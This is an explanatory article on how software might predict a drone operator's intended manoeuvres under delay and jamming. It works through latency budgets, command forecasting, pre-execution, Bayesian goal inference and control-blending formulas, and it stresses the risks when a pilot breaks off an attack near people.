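# Predicting the operator's intent in military drone control: misread inputs and adversarial exploitation

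## What is operator-intent prediction in drone control?

Operator-intent prediction uses software to estimate what a drone's remote operator wants the aircraft to do in the next few moments. The software draws on the operator's recent control movements, the scene around the drone and sometimes measurements of the operator, such as where they are looking. A control system can use the estimate to correct a clumsy command, replace one that interference has blocked, or begin a manoeuvre before the operator's command arrives.

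There is no public record of an armed drone in service that predicts its operator's next manoeuvre and carries it out before receiving the command. Researchers have built parts of such a system on laboratory robot arms, remotely driven ground vehicles and small civilian drones. Most of what we can say about military drones is based on those systems or inferred from them.

### The control loop

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from a camera on the aircraft and steers with a hand-held remote. Each stick movement becomes a radio command that sets how hard the rotors push and how fast the aircraft rotates. The pilot sees the drone's movement in the video and adjusts the controls. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study of remotely operated ground robots, cites a 1963 work by Sheridan and Ferrell for this feedback cycle.

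Delay enters on every leg. The same study separates the time the command spends in transit, the time the robot's software needs to process it, the time the body needs to respond and the time the video needs to come back. For a drone, which moves as one body, the wait between a stick movement and the sight of its result is roughly the sum:

T(total) = T(command) + T(processing) + T(motion) + T(video)

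Video and command delays can be short on a small civilian drone. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reports a delay of 48 milliseconds (ms) for its video system. With the fastest radio module it tested, a command took 56.5 ms to reach the drone and return in its feedback. The pilot's reaction time adds to these delays. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, recorded 21 experienced racing pilots in a simulator and found an average of 220 ms between an eye movement and the matching steering command.

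Suppose a pilot is flying towards a vehicle at 20 metres a second, and the picture and the command each take 100 ms to travel. People beside the vehicle come into the camera's view, and the pilot decides to break off to the left. With 220 ms for the pilot to react, the turn command reaches the drone 420 ms after the people appear, by which time the drone has flown 8.4 metres closer. Larger drones can have much longer links. Crews in distant ground stations fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, student crews now also learn to launch and land it over a satellite link. If the satellite is geostationary, the picture and the command each take about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, before any processing.

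The harm a delay does depends on the task and on who or what is steering. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a simulation of remote driving with 180 runs, an automatic controller kept the vehicle in its lane reliably while the picture arrived less than 150 ms late. Between 150 and 225 ms the completion rate collapsed, and extra delay on the commands made the failure begin sooner. In *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018), Zhao, Allison and colleagues had nine people steer a simulated quadcopter by tilting their heads, with a lag of 0.2 to 1.0 seconds caused by the aircraft's own slowness to tilt. A longer lag significantly increased the time they needed to finish the course, but its effects on flight path, missed waypoints and collisions were not significant. Over the sessions, the participants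 began moving their heads more slowly and through smaller angles. Because people adapt in this way, the driving result does not set a threshold for drone pilots. But a pilot who copes with delay by slowing down takes longer to manoeuvre, which is a problem when the manoeuvre is urgent.

Commands can also fail to arrive. *FoReCo* (Groshev, Martín-Pérez and colleagues, 2022) defines this problem for a robot arm on a wireless link, and the definition also applies to drones. A command that leaves the operator at time g and reaches the robot at time a has a delay of Δ = a − g. If Δ is larger than τ, the longest the robot can wait, the robot discards the command as out of date. A lost command has an infinite delay. In both cases the robot has no new command to execute, so it stops or repeats the last one it received, depending on its design.

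Jamming, which blocks a radio link with interference, can cause both faults. In the design that Groshev and colleagues describe, video returns by cable, so the operator can see the arm go wrong. A drone's video usually returns by radio, so jamming may stop the pilot from seeing the error as well as from correcting it.

### Manoeuvre intent and its neighbours

Manoeuvre intent is what the operator means the aircraft to do in the next moments, such as turn, climb or break off. The operator does not announce it, so software has to infer it from behaviour. The intent can also change faster than a command can cross the link. Military writing on drones uses "intent" to mean something quite different, and several functions that people call AI control do not predict the operator's next move.

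Commander's intent is the purpose and limits of a mission, which a commander states in advance. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes giving drones a version of it. In his fictional scenario, jamming cuts a group of reconnaissance drones off from their operators. The drones revert to tasks that the unit programmed before launch. They search named areas for listed enemy systems, then fly back towards where the link broke to report. The software follows these written instructions and does not estimate how the operator would have moved the controls.

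Spoken or typed tasking happens closer to the moment of action, but it also starts from an explicit order. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) invited companies to build software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into machine instructions. People familiar with the competition told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands and would not operate the drones or choose targets (*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, 2026). Such software can misunderstand an order, but the result can be checked against a record of what was ordered.

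In target lock, the drone follows an object that the operator has selected. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* examined videos of supposedly automated Ukrainian FPV attacks and judged the claims somewhat overblown, because an autopilot was holding the drone's course to its target after the command link had weakened or broken. The software may need to predict where the vehicle will go, but the operator's choice is fixed at the moment of selection. If our pilot locks on to the vehicle, then sees the people and cannot get a cancellation through the jamming, the drone flies on because of an old command, not a misprediction.

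Engineers also predict the motion of the drone itself. The system in *Cloud-Assisted Remote Control for Aerial Robots* (2025) uses delayed measurements and past control inputs to estimate where an aerial robot will be once the delay has elapsed. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) explains that a predictive display immediately shows the operator how the vehicle will probably respond to the current control input. Both methods estimate how a machine responds to commands already given. Intent prediction is harder because it estimates commands that a person has yet to give, and the person may change plans for reasons that are not in the data.

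### Three uses of prediction

Prediction can have more or less authority over the aircraft. The example of the pilot who breaks off from the vehicle after seeing the people illustrates the difference. Until then, every stick movement has pointed towards the vehicle, so software that learns from those movements would reasonably predict that the pilot will keep flying towards it.

**Adjusting the operator's input** gives prediction the least authority. The operator keeps sending commands and the software modifies them, which is known as shared control. According to *Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2019), some systems predict the operator's goal and help the robot towards it, while others step in only when a command is unsafe or clearly poor and substitute the nearest acceptable one. This use has the best evidence from real drones.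 *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020) describes an assistant that must work out which landing zone the pilot intends and then decide how much to help. A later study from the same line of work, *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), reports a physical trial with 28 pilots in which landing success was 51.4% without the assistant and 98.2% with it. Landing is a favourable case for prediction, since the pilot wants to put the aircraft down somewhere safe and seldom has a reason to abandon the attempt at the last second.

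Our pilot has a reason for pushing the stick hard left, but the software still rates "approach the vehicle" as the likeliest goal, so it may treat the movement as a wobble and soften it. The drone then turns wider than the pilot asked. How much wider depends on arbitration, the rule that sets how much weight each input gets. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a design for remote manipulation in which the split between operator and machine depends on the software's confidence in its estimate of the operator's intent. On a long straight approach, that confidence would probably be highest just before the pilot changed course. Even so, the pilot's command still turns the aircraft in the right direction, and if the pilot holds the stick over, the estimate should shift to match the pilot's intent.

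**Filling in for lost commands** leaves the software in sole control until the link returns and received commands take over again. Suppose jamming cuts the link just as the pilot pushes left, after a long run of approach commands. A simple drone would stop or repeat the last command, while a predictive one would carry out a forecast command, a guess at what the operator has just sent. Groshev and colleagues tested the idea on their robot arm, using a forecasting method that extends recent commands forward in time. Under real radio interference, it cut the arm's path error by more than half compared with repeating the last command. Their operators were repeatedly moving objects from one place to another, whereas the pilot's turn has no precedent in the recent commands, so the forecast would continue smoothly towards the vehicle. It would also become less reliable with every missing command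 because each new forecast builds on earlier ones, which is why the arm drifted further from its proper path.

**Pre-execution** goes furthest, since it needs no fault in the link. The software forecasts the next command, and the drone acts on the forecast before the real command arrives, or even before the operator has moved. When the forecast is right, the delay seems to disappear. In Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza's simulator, racing pilots looked where they were about to fly about a fifth of a second before their hands moved. A system that tracked our pilot's gaze could in principle begin the left turn before the stick moved. The closest tests used ground vehicles. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) used eye movements to help predict a remote driver's intended path and guided the vehicle by that prediction. In simulation with human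 drivers, it made the vehicle easier to handle and reduced their mental load once the delay exceeded 200 ms. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) has a wheeled or tracked robot adjust its motion in advance to suit the operator's inferred intention.

A drone that acts on a wrong prediction has already moved before the pilot's actual command arrives. If the software acts 0.3 seconds ahead and predicts a final burst of speed towards the vehicle when the pilot is about to turn away, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers at least six metres before the turn command arrives. It then has to shed the extra speed before it can get clear. Tracking the pilot's gaze would not reliably show intent either, since a pilot may glance left to check for a power line without intending to fly there.

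### Why anyone wants it, and what could go wrong

The most direct reason to predict an operator's intent is delay. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, published in a US Air Force journal, Thirtyacre argues that a lag in command and control affects the geometry of a dogfight much as slow decision-making by the pilot would. Jamming is another reason. It breaks the link that the pilot of an FPV drone needs to steer to the target, and a drone that can continue sensibly through a short loss of that link is harder to stop.

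Breaking Defense (2026) reports that an unmanned vehicle still needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly in all but the most basic tasks. Armed forces would like each operator to manage several vehicles and need less training. In the landing experiments in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), pilots of every level of experience did about equally well with the assistant, and better than the most proficient pilots who flew without it.

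None of these needs specifically requires intent prediction. Ukrainian and Russian units have countered jamming with fibre-optic cable, which carries commands where radio cannot, and with onboard guidance. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes software that takes over navigation and target recognition when the link fails, though it cannot yet replace the operator. These alternatives have limits, but they do not depend on predicting what the operator will do.

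That guess may be wrong, most likely when the operator does something new. *Robot Trajectron* (2024), a study of shared control for robot arms, notes that current intent estimators assume the user has one goal from the start and keeps it, which people do not always do. A pilot who breaks off an attack violates that assumption by changing goals, and a wrong guess at that moment could get people killed. Even helpful software can confuse people. Some pilots in the landing trials were unsure what the assistant was going to do or what they were supposed to do.

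The other worry is that an adversary may learn to anticipate the software's predictions. Someone who has watched how a type of drone behaves when commands stop arriving could, in principle, time the jamming so that the software's own forecast causes the damage. This scenario is inferred from how the forecasts work, and no drone experiment supports it. A manually flown drone can also be predictable if it always stops or repeats its last command when the signal is lost. The comparison depends on whether a learned predictor is easier for an adversary to exploit than that fixed rule.

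## How can a drone act on a command before it arrives?

In two laboratory robots, software stands in for commands that have not arrived. FoReCo, a robot-arm system from Groshev and colleagues, fills in for late or lost commands. A humanoid robot at Inria, a French research institute, uses pre-execution to move before its operator does. Neither robot flies, so everything below about how these methods would behave on a drone is inferred from how the methods work.

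### Forecasting a late command

Groshev and colleagues used a six-jointed arm that an operator steers with a joystick. Every 20 ms, the operator's computer sends a command containing a target position for each joint. FoReCo runs on the arm's side of the link and checks when each command arrives. Let a(i) be the arrival time of command i, Ω the normal interval between commands, and τ the extra time the arm can wait. FoReCo forecasts the next command if:

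a(i+1) > a(i) + Ω + τ

On this arm τ is zero, so the software makes a forecast as soon as 20 ms pass without a new command. Each forecast takes about 1.6 ms to compute on the arm's small onboard computer.

FoReCo passes the forecast to the arm's driver, the software that turns commands into motor movements, and the driver treats it as a command that arrived on time. This makes FoReCo easy to add to an existing robot. But the driver's input doesn't show which commands are forecasts, so the driver cannot move the arm more gently when acting on one. A drone with the same design would turn as hard on a forecast as on its pilot's command, unless its engineers labelled forecasts and gave them less control over the drone.

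The group compared three ways of making the forecast. A moving average takes the mean of the last few commands. Vector autoregression, a form of linear regression, predicts each joint's next position from the recent positions of all the joints:

next position of joint k = constant + sum of (learned weight × past position), over every joint and each of the last R commands

Including every joint helps because an arm's joints move together when it reaches for something. The third method was a neural network that processes the recent commands as a sequence. An experienced operator and an inexperienced one repeated a pick-and-place task 100 times, with commands sent by cable so that none were lost. The predictors were trained on the experienced operator's commands and tested on the other's.

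Regression was slightly more accurate than the moving average, and the neural network was the worst of the three. The network had 163,803 weights to learn and never settled on good values, so the result may reflect this network and dataset more than neural networks in general. Still, *Communication-Aware and Safety-Aware UAV Control via Predictive Latent Models* (2026) found something similar when predicting a simulated drone's motion, rather than a pilot's commands, many steps ahead. Nine in ten of the simple linear predictor's errors were below about 0.82 pixels, compared with 1.08 and 1.28 pixels for two neural networks. The practical difference was small, since all three predictors were within five pixels more than 99% of the time.

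FoReCo bases new forecasts on earlier ones, so its errors compound over a long gap. Suppose a much simpler predictor just repeats the last change in a drone's stick position. If the pilot moves the stick to 10% and then to 20% before the link fails, the software forecasts 30%, 40% and 50%. If the pilot actually stopped at 20%, the first forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points and the third by 30. FoReCo's regression is less crude because it has learned from recorded movements. When Groshev and colleagues deliberately dropped runs of 5, 10 or 25 commands, the longest lasting half a second, the average path error stayed between 1.35 and 9.27 mm.

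One way to limit this drift is to refit part of the model as it runs, which *Shapley Features for Robust Signal Prediction in Tactile Internet* (2025) does after every ten predicted samples of a remote operator's missing force, velocity and position signals. Groshev and colleagues suggest using the late commands that FoReCo now discards, since they still show what the operator did a moment ago and could correct later forecasts.

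FoReCo's main results come from a simulation and a test on a real arm. In the simulation, up to 25 arms shared a wireless network with interference. At worst, the path error was 368.74 mm when an arm repeated its last command and 19.83 mm with FoReCo, about an 18-fold reduction. In the test on the real arm, which used a real jammer, FoReCo reduced the error from 18.91 to 8.72 mm, about twofold. The reductions differ mainly because the arm without forecasting went much further off course in the simulation. With forecasting, the error was one or two centimetres at most in both tests.

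In the jammer test, a computer replayed the inexperienced operator's recorded commands over the jammed link for 30 seconds. This allows a comparison against a known path, but no live operator was watching the arm drift and trying to correct it. A pilot would try, and the forecast would not include that correction. Groshev and colleagues also say that FoReCo needs tasks that are in some way periodic, which might cover a routine patrol but not an abandoned attack.

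A drone's command link may also be more exposed to interference than a factory's. Lee, Maeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interference-Asymmetric UAV Remote Control Links* that an airborne drone has a direct line of sight to more sources of interference than the controller on the ground, so interference affects the commands going up to the drone more than the signals coming down. FoReCo would have more gaps to fill on such a link.

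### Acting ahead of the operator

*Prescient whole-body teleoperation of humanoid robots* (Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi, 2021) describes a system in which an operator wears a motion-capture suit and a child-sized humanoid robot called iCub copies the operator's movements. The operator sees the robot through a virtual-reality headset. To hide the delay, the robot performs each movement before the operator does, early enough that the delayed video matches what the operator is doing when it arrives.

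The robot can do this because it has recordings of similar movements. The operator first performed nine tasks, such as reaching for a bottle on a table or picking up a box, six times each over a connection with almost no delay. From the recordings of each task, the software built a set of movement primitives. A movement primitive is a probability distribution over paths: it holds the average path of, say, the right hand, and how much the recordings varied around that average at each moment. In mathematical form:

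y(t) = Φ(t)·w + noise, where w ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here y(t) is the position of the hand at time t, and Φ(t) is a fixed set of overlapping, bump-shaped curves spread over the length of the movement. The weights w set the height of each curve, so each recording corresponds to one set of weights. The average of those sets is μ, and Σ describes how the weights vary across recordings and which ones tend to rise and fall together.

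When the operator begins to move, the robot follows the delayed commands for about a second. During that time the software compares them with the average path of every task, picks the closest match and estimates how fast the operator is going. It then updates the forecast with each position y* that arrives:

new μ = μ + L·(y* − Φ·μ)

The bracket is the difference between where the operator's hand was and where the primitive predicted it would be. L sets how strongly the software corrects for that difference, and it is larger where the recordings varied more. The update also changes the forecast for the rest of the movement, because Σ links the movement's early and late parts. If recordings that started further right also finished further right, a start to the right shifts the predicted finish to the right.

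The robot then calculates how far ahead to act. It uses each command's timestamp to work out how long the command took to arrive, adds the expected video delay, and carries out the part of the forecast that lies that far ahead. To avoid a jerk, it blends gradually from the delayed commands into the forecast.

Penco and colleagues tested the method on 41 new repetitions of the recorded tasks. The table shows the error in the right hand's position, as a range over the three directions of movement. The first four rows show the error of the forecast alone, and the last two show the error in the robot's path with a total delay of about 1.5 seconds.

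| | Handling a box (cm) | Reaching for a bottle (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded path, ignoring live input | 2.98–3.76 | 2.71–3.71 |
| Forecast after about 1 second of input | 1.91–2.34 | 1.62–2.02 |
| Forecast after a quarter of the movement | 0.97–1.57 | 0.61–0.89 |
| Forecast after half of the movement | 0.52–0.78 | 0.35–0.50 |
| Delayed robot with prediction | 0.90–1.02 | 1.11–1.29 |
| Delayed robot without prediction | 2.95–3.36 | 4.15–4.97 |

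A robot can often still grasp an object when its error is one centimetre, but will probably miss at three or four. The figures for the delayed robot leave out the start of each movement, when the software is still recognising the task and blending into its forecast. That period matters more as the delay grows. With the blending included, the mean error in the hand's position was about 2.5 cm at a delay of one second and more than 10 cm at three seconds.

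The operator completed the tasks with delays of up to two seconds, but at two seconds the robot no longer followed the operator's way of doing them. In one trial the operator bent their back to pick up a box, and the robot picked it up by bending its knees instead. Too little of the operator's movement had reached the robot in time to change the forecast, so the robot used the average of its recordings. A similar substitution on a drone could matter a great deal, because the pilot may have chosen a route to keep clear of people or a power line.

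The group also used simulation to test situations that were missing from the recordings. When the operator reached around new obstacles, the error rose by at most half a centimetre. New bottle positions were harder. At a delay of 1.5 seconds, the average hand error was 4 cm, and the operator found the robot difficult to control with any longer delay. In both tests, the new movements stayed within the range that the recordings covered, so the results show only that the forecast can adapt to a variation on a familiar movement. Predicting a different kind of action by a pilot is a much harder problem.

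In case the operator changes their mind, the software keeps comparing the incoming commands with the learned movement. When the hand strays from the average path by more than the recorded variation plus 5 cm, the robot gradually switches back to the delayed commands. Penco and colleagues demonstrated this twice on a simulated robot. The check can only use commands that have already crossed the link, so the robot continues with the wrong movement until evidence of the change arrives. They also say that the system cannot anticipate a last-second change if the movement begins in the usual way. A pilot who breaks off a normal approach is making this kind of change.

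Prediction was also easier in the experiments than it would be in drone flying, because one highly experienced operator made slow movements that lasted about six or seven seconds. The software takes a second to recognise a movement. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 20 metres, and an urgent turn might already be over.

### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is how far beyond the last received command the software has to guess. For a drone that hides the whole delay, as the humanoid does, it follows from the two legs of the link. A picture that the drone takes now reaches the pilot after the video delay. To match the pilot's controls at that later moment, the drone must already be doing what the pilot will then command. Meanwhile, the newest command it has is already as old as the command delay. The horizon is therefore the sum:

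H = T(command) + T(video)

With a delay of 0.25 seconds each way, the software has to predict 0.5 seconds ahead. Suppose the drone is approaching a vehicle at 20 metres a second, and the pilot unexpectedly reverses course at time zero.

| Time | Pilot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 s | Still steering towards the vehicle | Starts acting on its forecast for time zero, which is to keep approaching |
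| 0 s | Moves the stick to turn back | Has already flown 5 m on wrong forecasts |
| +0.25 s | Holds the stick over | Receives the command after flying 10 m on wrong forecasts |
| +0.5 s | Sees the first picture of the drone responding | Has been responding for 0.25 s at most |

The drone covers the first five metres before the pilot has moved the stick. Ten metres is a minimum. One unexpected command may look like a slip of the hand, so software with a threshold like the humanoid's would wait for more evidence while the drone flew another two metres every tenth of a second. After that, the drone would still have to slow down and turn.

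An ordinary drone on the same link would also fly 10 metres between −0.25 and +0.25 seconds, because it would still be carrying out the pilot's earlier approach commands. So the wrong forecast adds no distance in steady, straight flight. It does harm when it includes something the pilot has not commanded, such as the burst of speed in the earlier example.

Delays on small civilian drones can be shorter than in this example. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured a small drone hovering 10 metres from its controller. Commands took about 26 ms on average and video about 175 ms, which would give a horizon of roughly 0.2 seconds, or four metres at 20 metres a second. Prediction may not be worthwhile at that delay. In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, the vehicle predicts its driver's intended path from delayed commands and a laser scan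 of its surroundings. The method compensates for delays shorter than the time it predicts ahead. In simulation with human drivers, it did not help at delays of 200 ms or less because the drivers adapted. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* added the driver's eye movements, which improved overall performance at almost every delay.

If drone pilots adapt in the same way, prediction can help most on slow links, such as satellite links. A wrong guess also lasts longest on those links. FoReCo only fills gaps in the commands, so its horizon instead starts at one command, or 20 ms, and grows until the link returns.

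### Simpler responses to a lost command

The simplest way for a drone to respond to a lost command is to repeat the last one, which requires no model of the operator. The effect depends on what the command specifies. On the arm in the FoReCo experiments, a command is a set of joint positions, so repeating it holds the arm in place. In the jammer test, the arm repeated one command for about a second, then took around 400 ms to settle after the link recovered. An FPV pilot's stick usually sets a rate of rotation, so repeating the command keeps the aircraft rotating. A roll command of 90 degrees a second, repeated for half a second, tips the drone another 45 degrees. The benefit of forecasting over repetition could therefore be larger or smaller on a drone than on the arm.

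A drone can also stop or return home. A quadcopter can level itself and hover, but it will drift if it cannot measure its own position. A hovering drone is also an easy target. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it can only circle. Returning home takes the drone away from danger and from anyone it might hurt, but it ends the task and depends on navigation that jamming may also have disrupted. Both responses are predictable, and neither takes the drone further into a manoeuvre that the pilot may have abandoned.

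Designers can combine a forecast with one of these fixed responses. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a drone that has to rejoin a carrier vehicle. If the connection drops briefly, the drone predicts the carrier's state and continues. If it goes too long without an update, it aborts the attempt while keeping its flight stable. The same rule could apply to forecasts of a pilot's commands, with a time limit short enough to keep the drift small.

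Another option is to send future commands in advance. In *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot*, Music, Molinari and colleagues (2018) used a small robot that falls over without constant correction. Every 35 ms, a remote computer sent it a packet with the command for that moment and a list of commands for the next few moments. If the next packet failed to arrive, the robot used the next command on the list. It stayed upright through three lost packets in a row, or at least 140 ms without an update. The robot also waited briefly before carrying out each command, so that every command took effect after the same delay. This matters because commands that arrive at irregular intervals can make a robot arm oscillate and vibrate, according to *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026).

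Music and colleagues used a computer as the controller, which can calculate its future commands. A pilot cannot send a list of future stick movements, so software at the pilot's end would have to predict them. Groshev and colleagues propose a version of this as future work, in which the software would start each forecast from the operator's real commands and attach it to the next packet. This would remove some of the compounding error, but the forecast could not change after the last packet got through. If the pilot broke off an approach a moment later, the drone would still be following the predicted approach commands.

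The drone would also have to discard the rest of the list as soon as the pilot's real command arrived. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, built a similar step into a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. When a human takes over, the robot immediately clears its queued actions.

Some systems leave the operator's commands unchanged and predict the current camera view instead. *Towards Real-Time Generation of Delay-Compensated Video Feeds for Outdoor Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Chakraborty, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that does this for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The software takes a delayed video frame, calculates where the operator's commands should have moved the robot since then, and generates the view from that position. A prediction error does not move the robot directly, but it could mislead the operator into giving a bad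 command. People or vehicles that appeared after the last frame would be missing from the generated view.

A robot can also continue without the operator's input or a prediction of it. *TEAR* (2026) keeps a locally run control policy ready in case the link to a robot arm degrades. In its simulated trials, longer delays mainly made the operator slower. Moderate packet loss had little effect on whether the task succeeded, but severe loss reduced the success rate. Delay and loss may therefore need different remedies. Slowness may be acceptable when a robot is moving oranges, as in these trials, but not when a pilot needs to turn away from people.

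### How close have flying drones come?

There appears to be no published flight test in which a drone carries out forecasts of its operator's stick commands. The nearest work on drones includes the system in *Cloud-Assisted Remote Control for Aerial Robots*, which predicts the drone's own position. Its operator only enters the next waypoint, so the software has no stick movements to predict. The drone that rejoins its carrier has flown outdoors, but it predicts a vehicle's motion rather than the operator's commands.

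Results from robot arms may not carry over well to aircraft, because a small error can affect different machines very differently. *Time-Series JEPA for Predictive Remote Control under Capacity-Limited Networks* (2024) studied a pendulum that a remote controller must keep balanced. With the baseline predictor, an error of more than 4% in the forecast command at the first lost packet led to a 40% error in the pendulum's state. A robot arm that receives a slightly wrong joint position ends up only slightly out of place. A drone probably falls between the two. Its onboard controller keeps it from tumbling, but a small error in heading or climb rate takes it further off course for as long as the forecast continues.

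## How does software infer a pilot's goal and share control?

FoReCo predicts an operator's next commands from recent ones but does not represent the operator's goal. Goal-inference software starts with a list of goals the pilot may have, such as approaching a vehicle or breaking off, and uses the pilot's commands to estimate how likely each one is. Arbitration then sets how much the software acts on the estimate. The drone experiments below cover only landing and photographing a target.

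### Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal after the pilot does something:

P(goal | input) = P(input | goal) × P(goal) / P(input)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the input. P(input | goal) is the likelihood, or how often pilots with that goal give that input. P(input) is the overall probability of the input, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

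Suppose the software has learned from recorded flights in which nine out of ten approaches to a vehicle continued to the end. It gives "continue the approach" a prior of 0.9 and "break off" a prior of 0.1. Our pilot sees people beside the vehicle and moves the stick slightly left. Pilots who are continuing also do this now and then to correct for wind, so the likelihood is 0.2 for continuing and 0.6 for breaking off. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the standard one:

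P(break off | slight left) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

The software still rates continuing as three times as likely as breaking off. The 0.25 probability of breaking off becomes the prior for the next input. A second slight left input raises that probability to 0.50, and a third to 0.75.

Each input triples the odds of breaking off, which start at one to nine, so the probability reaches 0.75 after three inputs. With equal priors, it would reach 0.75 after one. The pilot needs two more inputs because the software learned from routine flights that most approaches continue. If 99 out of 100 recorded approaches had continued, the probability of breaking off would be only 0.45 after four inputs and 0.71 after five.

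If the software reads the stick every 200 ms, the third input comes 0.4 seconds after the first. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers eight metres in that time. Reading the stick more often doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation treats the inputs as independent, and three readings taken 20 ms apart probably belong to one hand movement. Software that counted them as three separate pieces of evidence could mistake a wind correction for a decision to break off.

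The software recognizes a decisive movement faster. If 30% of pilots who are breaking off push the stick fully left, and only 1% of those who are continuing do, one such push raises the estimated probability of breaking off from 0.1 to 0.77. The delay therefore mostly affects a pilot who turns away gradually or hesitates. But the software needs recordings of emergency turns to learn those likelihoods, and routine flights contain few such turns. It also cannot infer a goal that is missing from its list, so it would classify a pilot who wants to circle the vehicle for a better look as either continuing or breaking off.

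### Blending the pilot's command with the software's

Once it has an estimate, the software can work out its own command for the likeliest goal and combine it with the pilot's:

u = (1 − a)·u_operator + a·u_software

Here u is the command the drone carries out, and a is the software's share of control, from 0 to 1. In many designs, a rises with the software's confidence. For two goals, a simple rule is a = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely goal. The software then has no influence when the goals are equally likely and full control when it is certain.

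Suppose the pilot's slight left input commands a turn of 20 degrees a second. The software's own command is to fly straight as long as it estimates that the pilot is more likely to continue than to break off. Once it estimates that breaking off is more likely, its command changes to a left turn at 60 degrees a second.

| Left inputs so far | Probability of breaking off | Software's share (a) | Software's command | Resulting turn |
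|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Straight | 10° a second |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | No effect | 20° a second |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 60° a second left | 40° a second |

The pilot has held the stick still, yet the turn is now four times as fast. The drone responds sluggishly at first, then more sharply than the pilot asked. A pilot might well push harder while the drone is sluggish, and that extra push would add to the software's own turn when the estimate changed. This follows from the formula, but none of the drone experiments below tested it.

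### Arbitration by uncertainty

With more than two goals, the probability of the likeliest one leaves out how the rest is divided. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* instead bases the split on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the goals:

Ĥ = −Σ b(g)·log b(g) / log n

The sum runs over the n possible goals, and b(g) is the current probability of goal g. Ĥ is 1 when every goal is equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

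The system controls a robot arm that picks items out of a container. It infers which of six goals the operator has from the direction of the joystick commands and from where the operator is looking on the screen. An eye tracker counts a look only if the eyes rest for at least 100 ms, because people see little during the rapid eye movements between looks. All six goals start with equal probability.

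Each update keeps a fifth of the old estimate unchanged to reduce the effect of stray inputs. This smoothing would also delay recognition of our pilot's turn. Starting from the 0.9 and 0.1 priors, three slight left inputs would raise the probability of breaking off to 0.43 instead of 0.75, and it would take a fourth to pass one half.

To move the arm, the software uses model predictive control: it plans ten steps ahead, chooses the path with the lowest cost and keeps replanning. Leaving out the arm's orientation, the cost at each step is:

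Ĥ × (distance from the operator's commanded position)² + (1 − Ĥ) × Σ b(g) × (distance from goal g)²

Both distances had the same weight in the experiment. Where no speed limit or obstacle gets in the way, the position with the lowest cost is therefore:

Ĥ × (operator's position) + (1 − Ĥ) × (average position of the goals, weighted by probability)

This is the blending formula with a = 1 − Ĥ. In our two-goal example, it gives the software less control than the simple rule does. At a probability of 0.75, the software's share is 0.19 instead of 0.5, and at 0.9 it is 0.53 instead of 0.8.

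The weighted average also has a drawback. If one likely goal is to the left of an obstacle and another is to the right, the average may lie on the obstacle. The planner keeps a minimum distance from obstacles, which should prevent a collision, but the robot could still end up between the two goals. For our pilot, averaging "reach the vehicle" and "turn away" produces a path close to the vehicle and the people beside it.

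Twenty people tested the system on a real robotic arm. They took 4.4 seconds to retrieve an item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two other methods of shared control. The study did not include plain manual control, so the results don't show how much sharing control itself helped. On average, the software took 2.6 seconds to become 90% confident of the goal. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 52 metres in that time. Participants picked the items in a set order, so they had no reason to change their minds halfway.

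### Choosing from ready-made manoeuvres

A drone can avoid compromises between goals by choosing one complete manoeuvre. In motion-primitive teleoperation, the software has a library of short paths that the aircraft can fly, such as a gentle left turn lasting one second. It removes the paths that would hit something and flies the remaining path that best matches the pilot's stick input. These paths come from the physics of the aircraft, while the humanoid robot's movement primitives came from recordings of a person.

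The software can match the pilot's input to a path in its library using the input alone, or it can also favour paths that it rates as more likely. The second method is intent prediction, and Bayes' rule shows how it could fail. Suppose the software gives a gentle left turn a prior of 0.25 and a hard left turn a prior of 0.05. The pilot then pushes the stick hard left, an input with a likelihood of 0.2 if the pilot wants the gentle turn and 0.8 if the pilot wants the hard one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.05 for the gentle turn and 0.04 for the hard turn, so the drone flies the gentle one. If the software dropped rarely used paths such as the hard turn from the library, the pilot could not command them at all.

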